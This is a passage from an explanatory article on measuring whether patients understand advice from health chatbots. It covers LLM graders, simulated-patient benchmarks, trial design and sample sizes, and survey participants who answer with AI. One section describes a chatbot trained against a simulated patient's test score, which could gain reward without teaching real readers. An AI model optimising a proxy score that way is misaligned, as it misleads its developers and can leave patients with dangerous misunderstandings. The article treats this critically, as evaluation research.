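To correct the figure, pharmacists can mark a random sample of the restatements without seeing the grader's verdicts. Suppose they mark 200, and judge 120 correct and 80 wrong. The grader had passed 114 of the 120 (95%) and 16 of the 80 (20%). The company can then calculate:

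> true share = (share passed − share of wrong answers passed) ÷ (share of correct answers passed − share of wrong answers passed)

This gives (0.65 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.60, the correct value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate the grader's two rates from a sample marked by both people and the model. In the paper's terms, this grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity (the share of wrong answers it fails) of 80%.

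The corrected figure needs a confidence interval, which evaluations of this kind typically leave out. With 16 passes among 80 wrong answers, the grader's true rate of passing wrong answers could be anywhere from about 13% to 30%. That uncertainty alone puts the corrected share between 54% and 64%. The pharmacists' 200 marks alone would also have given an estimate of 60%, with an interval from 53% to 67%. So the grader makes the overall figure only somewhat more precise, and its main advantage is that it can respond to all 1,000 users immediately.

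Graders can be more accurate than this one. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model judged a chatbot's answers in 1,285 exchanges with 112 Mayo Clinic patients who had questions about their procedures. Against physicians' judgments, it had a sensitivity of 94.6% and a specificity of 90.2%. Patients' restatements are shorter and messier than a chatbot's answers, so a company would have to measure these rates again on restatements.

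A correction can also go wrong when a company compares two versions of its chatbot. Suppose 60% of users understand version A and only 55% understand version B. Version B has a catchy phrase that users repeat without understanding it, so the grader passes 40% of their wrong restatements, compared with 20% for version A. Overall, the grader passes 70% of version B's users. If the company reuses the correction from version A, it estimates that 67% of users understand version B and wrongly chooses it over version A.

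Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data from MMLU-Pro, a general test of language models. Using one correction for two models reversed the comparison between them, with high apparent confidence in the wrong result. The company therefore needs a separate human-marked sample for each version, and ideally for groups such as people with strong accents. Fiedler also found that corrections are unreliable when the grader is weak, because a weak grader makes the divisor in the formula above small, which magnifies every error in the sample.

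The pharmacists' marks aren't perfect either. In *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, three people marked 902 short answers by medical students. Weighted kappa between pairs of markers was 0.90 to 0.92, and one marker's agreement with their own earlier marks was only 0.85. This is very good agreement, but patients' answers will probably be harder to mark.

Correcting the company's estimate doesn't help the 80 people who passed with the wrong schedule, because it doesn't change what anyone told them. A stricter grader would help. If it passed 85% of correct restatements and 2% of wrong ones, 90 people would have to answer an unnecessary second question, but only 8 would leave with a false pass instead of 80. For methotrexate, preventing those false passes is clearly worth the extra questions.

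### How simulated patients take a comprehension test

Testing people takes weeks and costs money, which makes simulated readers attractive. Two benchmarks use them to rate language models that explain hospital discharge instructions. In both, one model plays the educator and another plays a patient, based on real hospital records.

*DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave simulated patients different levels of education and health literacy and made some anxious or evasive. Each patient talked with an educator model about six topics, such as medicines and reasons to return to hospital, then took a ten-question multiple-choice exam written by clinical experts. Of the 18 educator models tested across 49 cases, GPT-5-mini did best, and its patients scored 84.9% on average.

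Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, had the lowest average, 52.9%, and scored 1.47 for language and delivery, compared with 4.13 for the best model. The simulated patients it talked to may have got about half the questions right mostly by guessing or from what the model playing them already knew about medicine. Testing the patients before the conversation as well would help to show how much they learned from it.

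*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) dealt with part of this problem by removing the medical details of the case from the simulated patient's instructions before the test, so that the simulated patient had to rely on the conversation. It then answered six open questions, and another model compared each answer with the discharge note. A correct answer earned 1 point, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The average is the Simulated Comprehension Score. A patient with three correct answers, two partly correct and one wrong would score 4 out of 6, or 0.67.

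GPT-5.5 scored highest of the eight educators, averaging 0.72 across 320 cases, but this does not mean that 72% of patients would understand. The simulated patient takes an open-book test, because it can refer to the whole conversation when it answers, and it never loses track of the text. An average score can also hide a failure on the one point that matters. A grader might well give Imran half marks for remembering that one medicine is weekly and the other daily, even though he has swapped them.

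Every educator did worst with distrustful patients. GPT-5.5 scored 0.80 with neutral patients and 0.53 with distrustful ones. Across models, scores dropped mostly because distrustful patients didn't restate their diagnosis. Real distrust may well get in the way of learning, but this result depends on how Llama-3.3-70B, which played the patients, portrayed distrust. It may have played someone who refuses to repeat a diagnosis rather than someone who hasn't understood it.

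Neither paper checked its comprehension scores against real patients. For DischargeSim, a nurse and a physician compared pairs of conversations, and their preferences matched the grading model's fairly well (kappa 0.59, compared with 0.72 between the two clinicians). This agreement supports the conversation ratings but not the exam. For DischargeBench, two emergency physicians talked to 48 simulated patients and agreed in at least 91% of their ratings that the patients fitted their assigned traits. Physicians also marked the test answers in 25 cases, and they agreed with each other more closely (weighted kappa 0.82) than the grading model agreed with a physician (0.62).

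A simulated patient can convince a doctor that it is real and still not make the mistakes that real patients make. Doctors may not be the best judges of this, since they often overestimate how much their own patients understand. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated DischargeBench against real encounters, and they present it as a screening step before human evaluation.

### Four models and 99 people

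*Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated readers with people, as *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025) had done earlier with GPT-4 and 96 human responses. Ma and colleagues recruited 99 adults online, and each read three of four real discharge summaries while imagining they were the patient. The summaries were short or long, and simple or difficult. For each one, participants answered eight questions about its content and two about how clear or difficult they found it, and they could refer to the text throughout.

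GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same questions. Each prompt gave the model a persona, including age, gender, ethnicity, education and how often the person saw a doctor. Each model answered every question ten times for each persona.

The researchers then compared the model's most common answer with that of the matching group of people. If the people most often chose A and the model most often chose C, the distance was two steps. For a baseline, they randomly split each group of people in half 200 times and measured the distance between the halves.

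| Average distance from people's commonest answer | Content, less educated | Content, better educated | Clarity, less educated | Clarity, better educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.63 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.38 | 1.13 |
| Other half of the same group | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

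No model matched people as well as people matched each other. Nearly all the models did better on content than on clarity, although Sonnet 4.5 was an exception for better-educated readers.

On the content questions, all four models were closer to people with a college degree than to people without one. This is worrying, because less educated patients are the ones a company most needs to hear from. But the difference is small. For Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 the gap was 0.03, which across 32 questions amounts to one step on one question. On a second measure, which counts all the answers and not only the most common, those two models were slightly closer to the less educated group.

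The second measure also has a flaw. On this measure, Opus 4.6 was closer to the less educated readers (0.76) than two halves of that group were to each other (0.82). A model can achieve this by always giving a middling answer, which is never far from anyone's. Such a model would be unsuitable for a safety test, because the people at risk are the ones with unusual answers.

The models also chose "I don't know" and "Not provided" too rarely. On three of the summaries, Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered that it could identify facts such as the diagnosis or the medicines, while 54% to 87% of people chose one of those two options. Ma and colleagues suggest that the model finds information that ordinary readers miss, and that it could not express doubt because it had to reply with a single letter. The second explanation is only partly convincing, since one of the letters stood for "I don't know".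 Asking for an explanation before the letter brought Sonnet 4.5's answers much closer to people's on the content of one summary, but made almost no difference to GPT-5.2's.

Models differed widely in how often they matched people's answers. On the questions with those options, Opus 4.6 gave people's most common answer 83% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 gave it only 24% of the time. A company that finds that one model resembles its users therefore can't assume that another will.

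Sonnet 4.5 also seems to have relied on a stereotype. When it played someone with little education, it tended to rate the summaries as less clear, but among real participants without a degree, "very clear" was the most common rating for three of the four summaries. Those participants may have been overconfident, in which case the model's lower ratings could be closer to what they understood. The study can't settle this, because it measured whether models and people gave the same answers, not whether the answers were right.

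That also limits the results on content. Some of those questions ask only whether people know something, such as "Do you know your diagnosis?", so the answers are people's ratings of their own understanding. If Imran were asked whether he knows how to take his medicines, he would say yes, as would a model playing him, and the study would count their answers as a perfect match.

The question about when to call the doctor is closer to a real test. Sonnet 4.5 always chose "all of the above". People's choices were split almost evenly between fever, chest pain and shortness of breath, the symptoms the summary emphasised, which suggests that most people ticked all three. People seem to have followed the text better than the model did, though the model may have missed that it could choose several options.

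The participants weren't patients, and only six of them were 55 or older. The study used only one summary of each type, so it can't separate the effect of length or difficulty from the effect of a particular text. But it is much better evidence about simulated readers than a benchmark without human participants, and it gives little reason to replace people with models.

### Screening with simulated readers, and training on them

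Simulated readers are more useful when they fail than when they pass. If a capable model can't work out from the methotrexate reply which medicine is taken weekly, the reply is probably ambiguous or incomplete, and many people will struggle too. If the model gets it right, that shows only that a very good reader can find the information, not how many people would make Imran's mistake. Telling the model to make mistakes doesn't help estimate that number, because it will make as many as the prompt suggests.

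A company with twenty drafts of the reply could use simulated readers to screen out the worst ones, then test the rest on people. It should also test one or two of the rejected drafts on people, to check that rejecting them was right. After each update to the chatbot, simulated readers could quickly check whether its reply still includes the fever warning and whether someone can find it.

Researchers can also fit simulated readers to human data before using them, as *KnowledgeGain* (2026) does for science news. Its simulated readers answer questions from background knowledge, read an article, form a short memory of it and answer again without looking back. The researchers adjusted the simulation until the distribution of its answers resembled that of real readers, and they intend it for scoring many articles before a final test with people. For medical advice, the simulation would have to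 reproduce the particular wrong answers that people give, and one that fits people's answers about last year's AI replies might not fit their answers about new ones.

Using simulated readers to train a chatbot is riskier than using them to screen its replies. Jang and colleagues trained NoteAid-Chatbot on practice conversations with a simulated patient, played by GPT-4o-mini. The simulated patient took a test after each conversation, and its score served as the chatbot's reward. As training went on, the scores rose and the chatbot's messages got shorter. Jang and colleagues think the messages got shorter because unnecessary information lowered the simulated patient's scores. Some of the chatbot's good conversational habits also weakened, because nothing rewarded them.

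The training could only fix mistakes that GPT-4o-mini made. If GPT-4o-mini never confuses a weekly medicine with a daily one, a chatbot gets no reward for keeping them apart, and might learn to put both in one terse sentence that Imran will misread. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the practice notes and the test questions, so if it omitted a warning from the test, the chatbot could leave that warning out of the conversation without lowering its reward.

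A rising score during training is therefore evidence that the chatbot has got better at teaching GPT-4o-mini. Shorter messages may well help people too, but the human evidence comes from four students. DischargeBench is intended only for evaluation, not training. This is sensible, because a company that trained on its simulated patients could no longer use their scores as an independent check. It would need to test the finished chatbot on people whose answers were not used in training, with questions the chatbot had no chance to teach to.

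## Running a trial that compares what readers understood

Suppose the company rewrites its methotrexate reply to put the weekly medicine and the daily one in separate paragraphs. If 85% of people who read the new version get the schedule right, the company still doesn't know whether the rewrite helped, because 85% might have understood the old version too. It needs a trial in which different people read different versions and answer the same questions.

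### Choosing the comparison

*A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 could help patients understand hospital notes. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite real discharge notes for four conditions, including pneumonia and stroke, for patients with low health literacy. Between December 2023 and February 2024, 553 patients of the Duke University health system each read two original notes and two rewritten ones. After each note, they answered four multiple-choice questions, such as why the patient was in hospital and which medicines the patient should take. They averaged 1.9 correct answers with the original notes and 3.1 with the rewritten ones, which they read in about half the time.

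That is a large gain, but doctors write discharge notes mainly for other doctors. Although the trial shows that GPT-4's versions are easier for patients than those notes, it doesn't show that they are better than an explanation a nurse would write for patients.

For the methotrexate reply, each possible comparison answers a different question:

| What the other group gets | What it would mean if the chatbot's readers did better |
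|---|---|
| The specialist's letter | The reply is clearer than a text meant for professionals |
| The printed leaflet | The reply is clearer than a text that experts wrote for patients |
| A search engine | People learn more from the chatbot than from looking things up themselves |
| A conversation with a pharmacist | The chatbot explains the drug better than a professional does |
| Nothing | The reply teaches people something they didn't already know |

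As the comparison, the company should choose whatever its users would otherwise rely on, which for a new methotrexate patient is probably the leaflet or a search engine. Search engines often show an AI-written answer above the links, so the researchers should record what people in the search group read. Otherwise, they may end up comparing one AI with another.

Some researchers have compared AI text with expert-written text, which is a harder test than comparing it with a discharge note. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) compared 18 summaries by ChatGPT-4o with 18 by people. Cochrane reviews survey the medical evidence on a question, and each comes with a summary for the public.

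A trial can also change just one feature of a text. In *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension*, 30 patients with heart failure read clinical text with abbreviations such as "HTN", and another 30 read it with the words spelled out. Any difference in comprehension beyond chance must come from the abbreviations. When GPT-4 rewrites a note, it changes the vocabulary, order, length and layout all at once, so a trial can show that the rewrite works but not which changes helped.

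### Letting chance decide who reads what

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If people chose their own version, the more careful readers might all pick the longer one.

*Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* (Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) used the simplest design. The researchers asked ChatGPT 4.0 to simplify five medical documents in late 2024. In the first half of 2025, an online survey randomly gave each of 576 patients of a German oral surgery clinic one document in its original or simplified form. On average, readers of the simplified documents answered 82.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.2% for readers of the originals.

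| Document | Original | Simplified | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 61.8% | 88.7% | 26.9 |
| MRI report | 53.7% | 80.3% | 26.6 |
| CT report | 68.8% | 87.9% | 19.1 |
| Surgical report | 75.2% | 92.9% | 17.7 |
| Pathology report | 51.3% | 61.2% | 9.9 |

The difference for the pathology report was not statistically significant.

*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026) used software that gave each person one of the two letters depending on whether their age was odd or even, so assignment was not random. In the first of its two studies, run online in 2023, 341 adults completed the test. The median score was 4 out of 5 among those who read GPT-4's letter and 2 among those who read the traditional one.

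Being 43 rather than 44 probably doesn't help anyone understand a letter, so this rule is nearly as good as chance. A predictable rule is riskier when staff enrol people by hand, because someone who knows the rule can steer certain patients into the group they favour. The groups in the first study did differ in that more people with a healthcare background got the AI letter. After adjusting for this and other characteristics, Bert and colleagues still found an advantage of about 1.4 points.

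In a *crossover* trial, everyone reads both versions in random order. *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026) reports one run in 2024 with 48 actors trained to play patients. Each actor read a doctor's discharge letter and GPT-4's version of it, and answered open questions after each. The actors did slightly better on whichever letter they read second, but this didn't favor either version much because each came second about half the time.

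A crossover trial needs fewer people because it compares each person with themselves, but it would not work for two versions of the methotrexate reply. Once someone has learned from the first version that the drug is taken weekly, their answer after reading the second shows very little about that version.

In *RELAY*, Chan and colleagues also had everyone read both kinds of text, but always in the same order. Fifty people first read three expert-written summaries of Cochrane reviews. Later, they asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions about each of three other reviews, and it then wrote them a personalised summary of each. They scored 9.03 out of 12 on the expert summaries and 9.83 on the personalised ones, a difference of 0.80 points (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39).

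Some of that gain may come from practice. Chan and colleagues fixed the order because talking to a chatbot might teach people something that would help them read the expert summaries. They note that scores didn't rise steadily within either half, but jumped when participants switched to the chatbot. That makes practice a less likely explanation, though people may also have tried harder when the task changed. If half of the participants had started with the chatbot, the researchers could have checked whether the order affected the scores.

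### Asking the same questions and marking them blind

Every group has to answer the same questions, and whoever chooses the questions should do so before seeing how the versions differ. Otherwise, they may leave out questions about points that one version doesn't mention.

This happened in the trial by Holderried and colleagues, although they reported it. Doctors listed 72 points that patients should learn from the letters, 24 for each of three diseases. GPT-4 left 5 of these out of its versions, and the researchers dropped those 5 from the scoring for both kinds of letter. Of the remaining 67 points, the actors fully stated 45.7% after reading GPT-4's letters and 38.5% after reading the doctors' letters.

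That comparison fairly measures how clearly the two letters explained what they both contained, but it ignores what GPT-4 left out. If the 5 points had counted as failures for GPT-4's letters, and readers of the doctors' letters had reported them as often as the other points, GPT-4's letters would have scored about 42.5% and the doctors' about 38.5%, reducing GPT-4's advantage from 7 percentage points to 4. Researchers should report both results.

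People marking open answers may be more generous to the version they expect to win. Two clinicians marked the actors' answers without knowing which letter each answer was about, and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.97). Hiding the version may not fully work, because an answer can repeat a phrase that appears in only one letter. To check, researchers can ask the markers to guess the version. If the markers are right much more than half the time, they can often tell which version they are marking.

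Researchers also have to decide whether to tell participants that AI wrote the text. Bert and colleagues did not mention AI, so its reputation could not affect the scores. But chatbot users know the text comes from AI and may read it with more suspicion. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* describes experiments in which people were less willing to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. Telling participants that AI wrote the text therefore brings a trial closer to measuring the service rather than the text alone.

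### How many people to recruit

Suppose 70% of people understand the schedule from the old reply, and the company would consider a rise to 80% worth having. It wants 80% *power*, meaning that if the rise is real, the trial has an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result. A standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

> n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (q − p)²

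Here p is the old share (0.7), q is the new one (0.8) and m is halfway between them (0.75). The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The calculation is (1.200 + 0.512)² ÷ 0.01, which gives about 293 people per group, or 586 in total.

Smaller differences need many more people:

| Share giving the answer, old version | New version | People per group |
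|---|---|---|
| 60% correct | 80% correct | about 81 |
| 70% correct | 80% correct | about 293 |
| 70% correct | 75% correct | about 1,251 |
| 3% dangerous | 1% dangerous | about 768 |

The last row matters most for methotrexate. A trial with 293 people per group would have a good chance of showing that more people understood the new version, but it could easily miss a fall in the number who planned to take too much.

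Stephan and colleagues based their sample size on an earlier study in which people rated simplified reports. The differences in ratings had been large, so they calculated that 26 people per version would be enough. If the outcome is a single question with a right and a wrong answer, a trial with 26 people per group can detect a rise in correct answers from 60% to about 93%, but not a much smaller rise.

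They recruited more than that, but fewer than 50 people per version completed the questions about the pathology report. Detecting a rise from 51% to 61% on one question would take about 390 people per group. Each person answered several questions, which helps, but the trial was still too small to show whether simplifying the pathology report works. Stephan and colleagues suggest that pathology reports are especially hard to put into everyday language. That may be true, but a real ten-point gain could also have failed to reach significance in a trial this small.

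Counting answers instead of people can make a trial look larger than it is. For the simplified MRI report, the significance test used 188 answers, which came from 47 people answering four questions each. Someone who gets one question right is more likely to get another right. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.3, the 188 answers contain about as much information as 99 independent ones (188 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.3)). The large difference for the MRI report would probably still be significant after this correction, but smaller differences might not be.

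### People who drop out

According to 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarises medical studies, Kumar and colleagues enrolled 1,039 people in their trial, and 553 finished it. Black participants and those without a bachelor's degree were overrepresented among the people who did not finish.

Everyone who finished had read both kinds of note, so the dropouts did not give one version better readers. The comparison is probably still fair for the people who stayed, but it is less clear whether the result applies to the 486 who left. GPT-4's versions helped Black patients and people with less health knowledge more than others, so the average gain might have been larger if everyone had finished. But the people who left may have struggled with GPT-4's versions too.

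When each person reads only one version, dropouts can bias the comparison. If a difficult text makes the weakest readers quit, the scores of those who remain will make it look easier than it is. In the trial by Stephan and colleagues, 73.2% of people with an original report completed the comprehension questions, compared with 79.2% of those with a simplified one. The researchers found no difference in dropout rates between the versions. If the original reports did lose more weak readers, the true benefit of simplifying would be larger than measured.

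Bert and colleagues calculated how much missing scores could change their result. In their online study, 25.9% of participants had no comprehension score, and the share was nearly the same in each group. Among the rest, the group given the AI letter scored 1.52 points higher on average. If everyone missing from the AI group had scored 0 and everyone missing from the other group had scored 5, the difference would be −0.17. With the opposite assumption, it would be 2.42. The first assumption is implausibly pessimistic, and even then the two groups' average scores would be about equal.

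A company can plan for dropouts by recruiting more people. If 53% finish, as in the Duke trial, it has to enrol about 550 per group to end up with 293. But if people without a degree keep dropping out, a larger trial will only give a more precise answer about people with one. A shorter test would probably help more. *RELAY* took participants 88 minutes on average, and 83 people completed the first stage but only 50 completed all three.

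### Readers with low health literacy

A version can raise the average score by helping confident readers while confusing everyone else. The trials of simplified notes suggest instead that readers who struggled with the originals gained more. In a preliminary analysis, Kumar and colleagues found that Black patients scored 0.63 points lower than White patients on the original notes, after accounting for measures of health literacy, but only 0.22 points lower on GPT-4's versions.

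The test may explain some of that. It had only four questions, so a patient who got three right with the original note could gain at most one point, while a patient who got one right could gain three. A longer test with harder questions would show whether the stronger readers could also gain more.

Bert and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared people with and without a healthcare background. With the traditional letter, median scores were 3 for people with that background and 1 for those without. With GPT-4's letter, they were 4 and 3.5. Stephan and colleagues could not make this kind of comparison because their anonymous survey did not ask about education or health literacy. Chan and colleagues did collect such data and found nothing that reliably predicted who gained from personalised summaries, but a sample of 50 people is too small to rule out many possible predictors.

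To find out whether the new methotrexate reply helps people with low health literacy, the company has to recruit enough of them. If they make up 15% of participants, a trial with 293 people per group includes only about 44 in each. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% among them alone would take 293 of them per group, or about 1,950 participants per group if the company recruits from the general public. Recruiting them specifically is cheaper. Showing that the new reply helps them more than it helps other people is harder still. Even if half the participants have low health literacy, detecting a 10-point difference between the two gains takes roughly four times as many people as detecting a 10-point gain overall.

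Kumar and colleagues recruited participants through an online patient portal, which they acknowledge probably favoured people with higher health literacy. Recruiting in waiting rooms or by phone would reach people who never log in.

### Participants who answer with AI

People who take online surveys can paste the questions into a chatbot. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones in the summer of 2025 and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They flagged people who copied questions and pasted in outside text, people who pasted something for every open-ended question, and people who admitted using AI. For the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site for researchers, and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

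These are estimates, since nobody knows for certain who used AI. They are also more than a year old, and they don't count people who used AI only to understand the questions. That use would also matter in a comprehension trial, because someone who pastes the methotrexate reply into another chatbot and asks what it means may understand the schedule from the second chatbot's explanation rather than from the reply being tested.

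Participants who use AI to answer the questions will make the versions look more alike if they score equally well on either one. If 8% of each group used AI this way, a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 9.2, and the trial would need about 18% more people to detect it. If 83.7% did, the difference would appear as 1.6 points, and the trial would almost certainly miss it. If people use AI more often when the text is hard, the harder version will look better than it is.

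AI use doesn't always raise scores. On a multiple-choice question that checked whether people had read a paragraph about the survey, 67.4% of the flagged participants answered correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. The chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried answered this question correctly, so the flagged participants probably clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention.

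Some obvious defences against participants using AI don't work well. All 150 Prolific participants denied using it, including those whose copying and pasting suggested otherwise. When the researchers disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of responses were very low quality, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about handling data. Flagged participants weren't faster than the others, so excluding people who finish suspiciously quickly won't remove them.

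Asking people not to use AI takes little effort and might help. On Prolific, 8% of participants were flagged without the request and none with it, though with 50 people in each group this difference could be due to chance. The request also stopped some software agents, which can fill in a survey without a person. In tests in February 2026, Claude's agent completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts, but refused all 30 times when the survey included a request for people's own answers. Perplexity's agent still completed 7 of 30 surveys with that request.

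A company testing the methotrexate reply could ask participants at the start not to use AI, ask at the end whether they did, and, with their consent, record copying and pasting. It should decide beforehand whom to exclude, apply the same rule to every group, and report the results with and without those people. For the points that are most dangerous to misunderstand, it could also test some people in a clinic or over a video call.

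### Why AI text wins some trials and loses another

In the five trials with comprehension scores, people understood more from the AI text. But when Guo and colleagues compared GPT-4's summaries with ones people had written for the public, readers understood the human summaries better.

| Trial | Model | Comparison text | Score with comparison text | Score with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4 | Doctors' notes | 1.9 of 4 | 3.1 of 4 |
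| Stephan and colleagues | ChatGPT 4.0 | Doctors' reports | 62.2% | 82.2% |
| Bert and colleagues, online study | GPT-4 | Traditional discharge letter | Median 2 of 5 | Median 4 of 5 |
| Holderried and colleagues | GPT-4 | Doctors' letters | 38.5% | 45.7% |
| Chan and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Experts' summaries for the public | 9.03 of 12 | 9.83 of 12 |

The comparison text probably explains most of this. The first four trials compared GPT-4 with text in the style that doctors use for each other, which leaves much more room for improvement than a summary already written for the public. *RELAY* found a gain of about 7 percentage points over public summaries, compared with 30 in the trial by Kumar and colleagues. *RELAY* also used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and readers could ask it questions first, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result.

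The questions also affect the results. Multiple-choice questions gave larger gains than the open questions that Holderried and colleagues used, and the points that questions test can favour one text. In *RELAY*, every question had to be answerable from the plain-language summary alone. This presumably means the expert summary, since the personalised ones didn't exist yet, so the questions probably did not favour the AI.

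The AI text may also benefit from being shorter. The personalised summaries averaged 285 words and the expert ones 398, so readers had less to search through. But length can't fully explain the result in the study by Bert and colleagues, where the letters had 365 and 388 words and nearly identical readability scores. GPT-4's letter had a clearer structure and explained more.

People who already know a lot have less to gain. In their second study, Bert and colleagues tested 791 medical and nursing students, using longer letters and a six-point test. The median score rose only from 3 to 4.

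A text that people understand better overall may still not help them with the most important points. In Holderried and colleagues' study, the share of points about medicines that actors fully stated rose from 50.8% to 66.9% with GPT-4's letters. For points about preventing complications, including spotting them early, the share rose only from about 27% to 30%. Neither of Bert and colleagues' studies found a significant improvement in whether people could identify the follow-up appointment.

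### Advice that people reach in conversation

These trials mostly tested whether people understood a finished text. A chatbot user also has to ask the right questions, mention the right facts and combine several replies. Someone who never mentions that they take an antibiotic may understand all the advice about another drug and still not learn that the two interact.

A conversation can also make people understand a text less well. In *RELAY*, 13 of the 50 participants scored lower after using the chatbot, 5 of them by more than one point. Chan and colleagues read those five conversations. One participant had asked about a review that found programmes in childcare centres made little or no difference to children's diet or exercise. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, and the participant then chose answers that contradicted the review. Another asked only what terms meant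 and got questions about the results wrong. These drops could also be due to chance, since all five had scored unusually well beforehand.

Researchers can use a scripted conversation to give every participant the same advice. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), participants clicked "Send" to submit a question the researchers had written, then watched a prepared answer appear. This let the researchers isolate the effect of different warnings about AI. But participants couldn't ask a bad question or leave out a fact, which is how many real conversations go wrong. The study measured trust and confidence, not comprehension.

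A trial with a live chatbot is closer to real use. In *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*, Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned hospital patients with osteoporosis to either a specially designed chatbot or traditional health education. The trial ran from February 2024 to March 2025. This design can show which kind of teaching works better overall, but not whether any difference comes from clearer explanations, more questions or more time.

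Trials that compare what readers understood are still uncommon. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found 10 studies of chatbots for assessing symptoms or managing one's own care, and their evidence came mainly from people's self-reported views and use. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tanaka and colleagues in which laypeople could misinterpret advice about emergency visits even when experts had judged it accurate.

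*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a trial from outside medicine with a useful design. People decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, to another person or to nobody. Those who got advice stated their plans before the conversation, so the researchers could see whether it changed their minds. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed what they did with the money, so their preference would have been a poor guide to the effect of the advice.

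To test advice about methotrexate, the company could describe the same imaginary patient to every participant. She has just received both medicines and gets a fever in the third week. One group would use the chatbot, one would use a search engine and one would talk to a pharmacist. Everyone would then say what the patient should take on Tuesday and what she should do about the fever.

The main analysis has to include everyone in the group they were assigned to, even people who never asked the chatbot about side effects. Chatbot users who received the fever warning probably ask better questions, so counting only them would make for an unfair comparison with the pharmacist's group, which includes people who don't. Afterwards, the stored conversations can help the company decide whether the chatbot should volunteer the warning or word it differently.

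### Accurate understanding of wrong advice

A comprehension test that checks people's answers only against what the chatbot told them will pass someone who has correctly understood dangerous advice.

Wrong advice is a real possibility. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, on written cases. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and care that was too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have dealt with at home. Users who understood that wrong advice better would have been more likely to make the wrong decision.

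Researchers therefore have to score accuracy and comprehension together. Suppose 1,000 people use each of two chatbots. Chatbot A gives correct advice 90% of the time, and 80% of its users understand the advice, whether it is right or wrong. Chatbot B gives correct advice 70% of the time, and 95% of its users understand the advice.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice, understood | 720 | 665 |
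| Correct advice, misunderstood | 180 | 35 |
| Wrong advice, understood | 80 | 285 |
| Wrong advice, misunderstood | 20 | 15 |

Chatbot B would easily win a trial that measured only comprehension, but chatbot A gives more people correct advice that they understand. Measuring only accuracy could also mislead the company. A third chatbot that was right 95% of the time but understood by only 70% of people would give 665 people correct advice that they understood, no more than chatbot B.

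The table also shows that chatbot A needs clearer explanations, while making chatbot B clearer would mostly help people follow its mistakes. These two problems may not be independent, because a model that makes mistakes about a drug may also explain it badly. Researchers should therefore count each combination instead of multiplying two averages from different studies.

Clinicians have to judge whether the advice was correct, because users often can't. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study in which experts and non-experts judged 94 answers from ChatGPT-4.0 to questions about symptoms. Both groups considered an answer correct in 31% of cases, and they agreed on 34% of the answers. The clinicians should mark the stored advice without seeing how the user answered the test, or they may decide that an ambiguous sentence was clear because the user happened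 to read it correctly.

Each user's answer then gets two marks, one for whether it matches what the chatbot told them and one for whether it is medically safe. "Methotrexate every morning" is marked unsafe whatever the chatbot wrote. If it doesn't match what the chatbot wrote, the user misread good advice. If it does match, the chatbot was wrong, and the company should correct the advice before testing another reader.

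## Measuring understanding in a service already in use

A trial shows what its participants understood from one version of a chatbot. Once the methotrexate reply is in use, patients who would never have joined a trial will read it, and they will ask things the researchers didn't think of. The model may also change. OpenAI released a new model to its free users in March 2026 and another in May. A company therefore has to ask some of its current users to find out what they understand.

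### Whom to ask, and when

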